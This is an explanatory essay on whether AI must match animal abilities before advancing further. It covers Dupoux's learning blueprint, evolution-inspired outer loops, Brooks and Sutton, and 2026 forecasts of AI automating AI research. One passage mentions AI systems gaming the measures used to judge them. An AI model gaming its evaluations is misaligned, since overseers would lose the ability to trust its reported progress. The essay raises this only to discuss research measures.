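Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a nut worth 1 that a squirrel can reach after three steps is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 now, more than a scrap worth 0.6 that is available immediately. System B can discover solutions nobody has demonstrated, but it usually needs an enormous number of attempts.

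Each system can make up for the other's weakness. System A can give System B a simpler description of the world and predict what an action will do, so that System B needs fewer attempts. It can also provide a form of curiosity by rewarding System B for visiting places where System A's predictions are poor. System B can collect better data for System A by moving to where there is something to learn, or by pushing an object to see what happens.

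System M controls which kind of learning happens when. It monitors a few simple signals, rather than processing images or muscle commands itself, and opens or closes the connections between System A, System B and a memory of past events. The signals can be internal, such as uncertainty or a large prediction error; bodily, such as pain or low energy; or sights that matter to the species, such as a face or an object approaching fast. During sleep, for example, System M would disconnect the senses and muscles and send stored memories to the two learning systems. A child with a new toy might switch from random play to watching a friend once play stopped producing anything new.

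Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M never learns, and that evolution fixes its rules in advance. They point out that many of the signals are easy to compute. For example, a baby's preference for faces comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. In their account, people can still learn better ways of learning, for example at school, because fixed rules such as "pay attention to someone who is looking at you and pointing" are enough to let them learn from a teacher.

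### Evolution as an outer loop

The three systems depend on one another, so it is hard to know how to start them. System A needs interesting data from System B, System B needs a usable description of the world from System A, and System M needs sensible signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues would let a second process, modelled on evolution, find a starting state that works. An artificial genome φ sets up all three:

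A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

The inner loop is one lifetime, in which Systems A and B learn from the environment while M stays the same:

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

The outer loop searches for the φ that minimises 𝓛(A₀…A_K, B₀…B_K), a score for the whole life. Engineers would write only this score and the environments.

A very small case shows what each loop contributes. Suppose an animal has to guess where food lies along a line. The food is at position 8 in half of all lives and at 12 in the other half. The animal inherits its first guess and gets three tries, and the score is the sum of its squared errors. If it learns, it moves its guess halfway to the food after each try. Starting from 10, its errors are 2, 1 and 0.5, which gives 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. The averages over both kinds of life are:

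| Inherited first guess | No learning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 312 | 136.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 5.25 |

Inheritance helps more than learning here, but the best result needs both. The outer loop can't find a better first guess than 10 because the food moves between lives, but it can also improve the learning rule. An animal that moves its guess all the way to the food after the first try scores 4, though a more cautious rule would be better if the animal saw the food only dimly.

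The outer loop takes a lot of computation because it has to simulate entire lives to compare one genome with another. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of simulated lives, each containing millions of experiences, or at least 10^12 learning steps in total. Simulating a million one-year lives at a thousand times real speed would take one machine 1,000 years. A thousand machines could do it in a year, which is manageable if the learners are small. But if each life used as much electricity as training GPT-3, about 1,000 megawatt-hours, a million lives would use a billion megawatt-hours, or roughly 3% of the electricity the world generates in a year.

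A million lives may also be far too few, since Zador estimates that natural evolution took quadrillions. Shuvaev and colleagues needed only 500 rounds in their digit test because they copied learned weights back into the genome. Engineers can do the same, and a practical outer loop will probably need a similar shortcut.

### Inborn drives without simulated evolution

Byrnes, who expects another kind of AI to overtake LLMs, thinks people can build AI without the outer loop. He divides the brain into a large part that starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that holds inborn drives such as hunger, fear and an interest in others. The smaller part supplies the rewards that steer the larger one. An AI built this way would combine a powerful learning algorithm like the brain's with drives that its programmers write.

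Byrnes's plan fits the genomic bottleneck, because one learning algorithm and a list of drives take up far less space in a genome than the wiring of a trained brain. It differs from Zador's view mainly in how much skill must be present from the start. A colt's first steps support Zador's view, although circuits outside the large learning part of the brain could produce them. Byrnes's plan is also compatible with the finding that mutant mice without a cortex or hippocampus learned a labyrinth, because he thinks other regions, such as the striatum and cerebellum, also learn from scratch.

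Byrnes also doubts that an outer loop could design a learning algorithm too complicated for people to understand, because the loop would not gather enough information. A rough count supports him. If the only information from each life is whether the animal survived, a million lives provide at most a million bits, while the human genome holds six billion. A more detailed score would provide more information, but the search would still have to start from a design that people had mostly worked out. The weakness of Byrnes's own plan is that nobody yet knows the brain's learning algorithm well enough to write it down.

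### Growing a machine in stages

An inherited design can produce a brain that is still developing as the animal learns. Minai (2023), in *Deep Intelligence*, emphasises this period of development. A baby at first sees poorly and controls its body only roughly, so it begins by mastering a simple version of seeing and moving. Each later stage adds a little more to see or move.

Learning in stages can be much easier than learning everything at once. Suppose a robot has ten joints with five positions each, which gives 5^10, or almost ten million, possible arrangements. If the robot learns two joints at a time and keeps what it has learned, it has to try only 25 combinations in each of five stages, or 125 in total. It needs more trials if adding new joints spoils the settings of the old ones. Minai's solution is modularity, meaning that the body and brain consist of parts that work fairly independently.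 An animal's spinal cord, for example, already makes groups of muscles act together, so the brain can choose a movement without commanding every muscle.

Minai proposes that engineers take an agent's parts and order of growth from biology rather than simulate evolution. They would begin with a simple but complete agent that can sense, decide and move, let it learn, then add or duplicate parts and let it learn again. In a later statement, included in the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, Minai describes this as creating artificial species and hopes that designers will build "dogs, not wolves" by giving the species cooperative drives.

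Some of Minai's criticisms of deep learning have quickly become outdated, such as the complaint that most systems can do only one task, but the case for development does not depend on them. There is little direct evidence for the full design. Minai cites a small hippocampus-like navigation model from his own laboratory. It first formed a map of its surroundings without reward, and could then learn a route to a goal from a single success. The model combines prepared structure with fast learning, which Shuvaev's networks did not, but only for one skill in a simple setting.

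### The parts that exist

Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away. Systems A and B already work together in games. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned a model of each game it played and used that model to plan. The robot models that start from images and text also combine the two kinds of learning, but engineers decide in advance when each takes place.

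Researchers have built only parts of System M. One reinforcement-learning method replays past experiences more often if they were surprising. Another program learned to plan when a problem was hard enough to justify it and to react quickly otherwise. Two-level optimisation is an established technique, but researchers have mostly used it on fairly simple problems. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, nobody had yet imitated evolution well enough to discover powerful new network designs systematically.

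Testing whether a complete system works will take some care. Dupoux and colleagues suggest counting how many tries a machine and a person need to learn a new video game. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a machine could pass such a test without a System M. They also suggest giving a machine only as many hours of speech as a child hears and testing whether it learns the language. Knowledge from the internet would help less on this second test.

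## Must AI match animals before it can go further?

Continual learning, world models and artificial genomes are all attempts to give machines something animals have. Sutton thinks understanding an animal such as a squirrel is most of the work of understanding human intelligence. But AI is already better than most people at mathematics without having a squirrel's abilities, so it may be able to skip the animal stage or reach it last.

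### The squirrel argument

In their 2025 interview, Patel wanted to know what sets humans apart, since no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton was more interested in what humans share with other animals. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, because language is only "a small veneer" on top.

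Squirrels and people both predict what will happen, try things and repeat what works. People could do this long before they could talk, and Sutton regards everything they later learned from one another as a small addition. He therefore argues that someone who could build these abilities into a machine would have little left to add.

Even if this is right, AI may not have to match a squirrel first. Sutton claims that understanding a squirrel would be nearly enough, not that it is the only way. Understanding human intelligence is also a different goal from building a capable machine. Engineers wrote chess programs that beat every human player without finding out how humans play chess.

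It is also unclear how thin the veneer of language is. Sutton has elsewhere put language at a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, which is more than "veneer" suggests. And chimpanzees and humans have much the same brain parts, but only humans do science, so a small change in a brain can make a large difference to what an animal can do.

### Brooks's argument from evolution

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a similar case 35 years earlier. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, compared how long the stages of evolution took. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million, mammals 250 million and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Some of these dates are now out of date, but correcting them would not change the pattern. Humans have existed for only

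2.5 million / 550 million ≈ 0.5%

of the time since the first fish, and writing for about 0.001% of it. Brooks inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about well enough to survive and reproduce. The hard part must be the part that took so long.

Brooks also considered that evolution might have sped up because symbols were the key invention, in which case AI researchers could skip the slow early stages and start with symbols. He rejected this explanation because robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than robots like his own, which linked sensing directly to movement. One of his group's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices taking empty soda cans from people's desks, with no central model of the office. The part that drove it up to a can sent no message to the arm, which started searching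 when the wheels stopped.

### What evolutionary time measures

The first problem with Brooks's inference is that evolutionary time is not a reliable measure of difficulty. About 84% of those 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish appeared. If time measured difficulty, making cells and simple bodies would be the hardest part of intelligence, and AI researchers ought to be working on that.

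If an ability took a long time to evolve, that doesn't necessarily mean it was hard to evolve. A species that does well with a simple nervous system may keep it for 100 million years, and a useful mutation may spread only after the climate changes or a new predator arrives. A short time is better evidence that a step was small, because it limits how much genetic change can accumulate. 2.5 million years is about 100,000 generations of 25 years, so Brooks was probably right that reasoning was a fairly small step for an ape. But a computer starts with exact memory, fast arithmetic and a vast amount of human writing instead of an ape's brain, so algebra may be a smaller step for it than climbing a tree.

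AI also doesn't have to gain abilities in the order that evolution produced them. Every human ancestor had to eat and escape predators, so evolution could never have produced a mathematician that couldn't keep itself alive. Engineers can build a system that does mathematics but has no survival skills, because they supply its electricity.

Brooks's supporters could answer that LLMs did not really skip the animal stage. LLMs learn from text written by people with bodies, so they benefit from the evolution that produced those people. This is true, and it may be why LLMs are worst at things people never write down. But the text now exists, and a machine can learn from it without repeating that evolution. Relying on text limits a machine only when it needs knowledge that nobody has recorded.

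The evidence from robots has also changed. LLMs, which started with text rather than movement, now lead one combined rating of robot models. Brooks still has a point about balance, because a walking robot needs a fast controller beneath the LLM, much like the lower layers of his own machines.

### Where a missing animal ability holds AI back

AI has gone further in mathematics without matching animals. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the best LLMs could still only rarely load a simulated dishwasher.

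A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, because an ability that all mammals have may be useful in jobs that no animal does. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities. A human editor presumably improves over months of corrections from the same client, and may not be able to put everything they learned into words.

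If that is the obstacle, AI needs a squirrel's ability to learn continually, or some substitute for it, but not the squirrel's other abilities.

### AI research as a source of the missing ideas

Even if AI needs new ideas, AI itself may be able to find them. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

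What changed his mind most was mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research:

- METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.
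- Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
- Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of users went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

METR's finding is the strongest of these because it comes from outsiders and concerns output, while OpenAI's figure shows only how much its researchers spend. A company can finish well-scoped tasks twice as fast without having new ideas twice as often.

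The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this objection about mathematics, where he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, as opposed to proving what others have conjectured. Patel accepts that progress has been lopsided, but thinks this imbalance matters less in machine learning. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and a proof is often only a means to that. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, so testing thousands of guesses would be very valuable even if nobody learned why the good ones worked.

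Patel uses the transformer as an example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the value of attention, the transformer's method of passing information between distant parts of a text. AlexNet and reasoning models also combined existing ideas. If the missing ideas are of this kind, researchers could find them by patiently searching old papers.

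But the search needs a way to recognise success. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, says that most of the work of building general AI is defining measures that a system can't game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as a model's error in predicting unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to help with other tasks too. Researchers designed the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and both proved useful for much more.

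This answer works better for some animal abilities than for others. A computer can train a network on 5,000 tasks in a row and check whether it still learns, without human judgement. Testing whether a robot keeps a skill for years in a real house takes years, unless a simulator is good enough to replace the house. Some ideas, like the transformer, also show their full advantage only at scale. An AI that does research could propose such ideas much faster than people do, but someone would still have to pay for the large training runs needed to test them.

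### Erdil's slower forecast

Patel's date depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), he discussed how far this loop would go with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes ten years of progress in perhaps six months with a fixed supply of chips and little new data from the world.

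A simple calculation shows why they can look at the same progress and disagree so much. Suppose AI's efficiency doubles in 12 months, each doubling makes research twice as fast, and each new doubling takes k times as much work as the last. The nth doubling then takes

12 × (k/2)^(n−1) months

If k is 1.5, the first three doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and the first ten take less than four years in total. If k is 2, ten doublings take ten years. If k is 3, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and ten take about 113 years. These cases are hard to tell apart after only a year or two of faster research, because the first doubling takes a year in all of them.

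Erdil thinks the evidence for a long-lasting loop is too weak, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The history of algorithms partly supports Erdil, since most of the measured gains depended on rising compute. If future ideas also need growing compute to produce gains, research on a fixed supply of chips will slow down, unless automated researchers find ideas that don't need more compute.

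Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He used to be more cautious, partly for reasons like Brooks's. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more for US economic growth to exceed 5% a year. He cited Moravec's paradox, slow progress in common sense and acting independently, and how long some abilities took to evolve. Fast growth and full automation are different milestones, so we can't tell exactly how far his view has moved by comparing the two forecasts.

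Erdil expects, though, that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He forecasts slower progress than the other side in this debate, but he still expects machines to gain some of the physical skills they lack quickly. His main doubt is about the feedback loop.

Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects that problems such as the amount of data models need will "melt away" soon afterwards. On this view, AI would become a superhuman researcher first and learn as efficiently as an animal later, the reverse of Sutton's order.

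Other forecasters also moved closer to Kokotajlo's forecast that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's report led many people to reconsider their dates, though many sceptics remained.

### What surveys of researchers found

In the best-known survey on whether scaling will be enough, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. The 76% may describe fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with bodies.

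The wording covers all current approaches, though the result is often read as a vote against LLMs alone. The result also doesn't separate people who think AI needs another idea like the transformer from those who think it needs a body. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists several gaps named in the accompanying study, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and contact with the real world. Brooks was one of the study's 24 panel members. Of the respondents who chose to answer about embodiment, 75% agreed that it was important for the future of AI research, which is a weaker claim than that AI can't advance without it.

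The survey appeared in March 2025, when reasoning models were about six months old. It also found that 61.8% of those who answered on reasoning thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That view has held up poorly, since the leading systems of 2026 reason mainly with neural networks, though they use symbolic tools such as Lean to check proofs.

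*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, describes a newer survey about when AGI will arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050.

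There are good reasons not to rely on such dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers give substantially different answers when the question is framed differently, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Forecasters have also mostly underestimated recent progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. This is a reason to suspect that the 2050 estimate is too late, though it isn't proof, because the progress of those 18 months may not continue.

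### Disagreements about facts and about "general"

The forecasts are about different events:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research runs without people | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
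| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI beats most experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | median 2050 |

Different definitions don't explain all of the spread. The panel's milestone excludes all physical work, so it should be easier to reach than Erdil's, yet the panel's date is ten years later. The panel answered before the proofs of autumn 2026, but it probably also disagreed with Erdil about how fast AI was improving. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about facts. If AI research speeds up for several years while the supply of chips barely grows, Erdil will have been wrong about the feedback loop, whichever definition of "general" we use.

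Sutton's 2025 dispute with Patel was more about what intelligence means. Patel remarked that all mammals learn continually and AI systems don't, while AI can do mathematics that almost no animal can. Sutton agreed that this was Moravec's paradox. They accepted the same facts but disagreed about which ability mattered more. Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks an agent needs to keep learning from the world to have it. A machine with fixed weights that did every desk job better than people would easily meet the panel's definition of AGI but lack the continual learning that Sutton considers basic.

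Sutton's prediction that systems learning from their own experience will overtake LLMs is empirical, though, and could turn out to be wrong. If LLMs automate AI research and then help to design such a system, he will have been right that AI was heading towards systems of this kind but wrong about how it would reach them.
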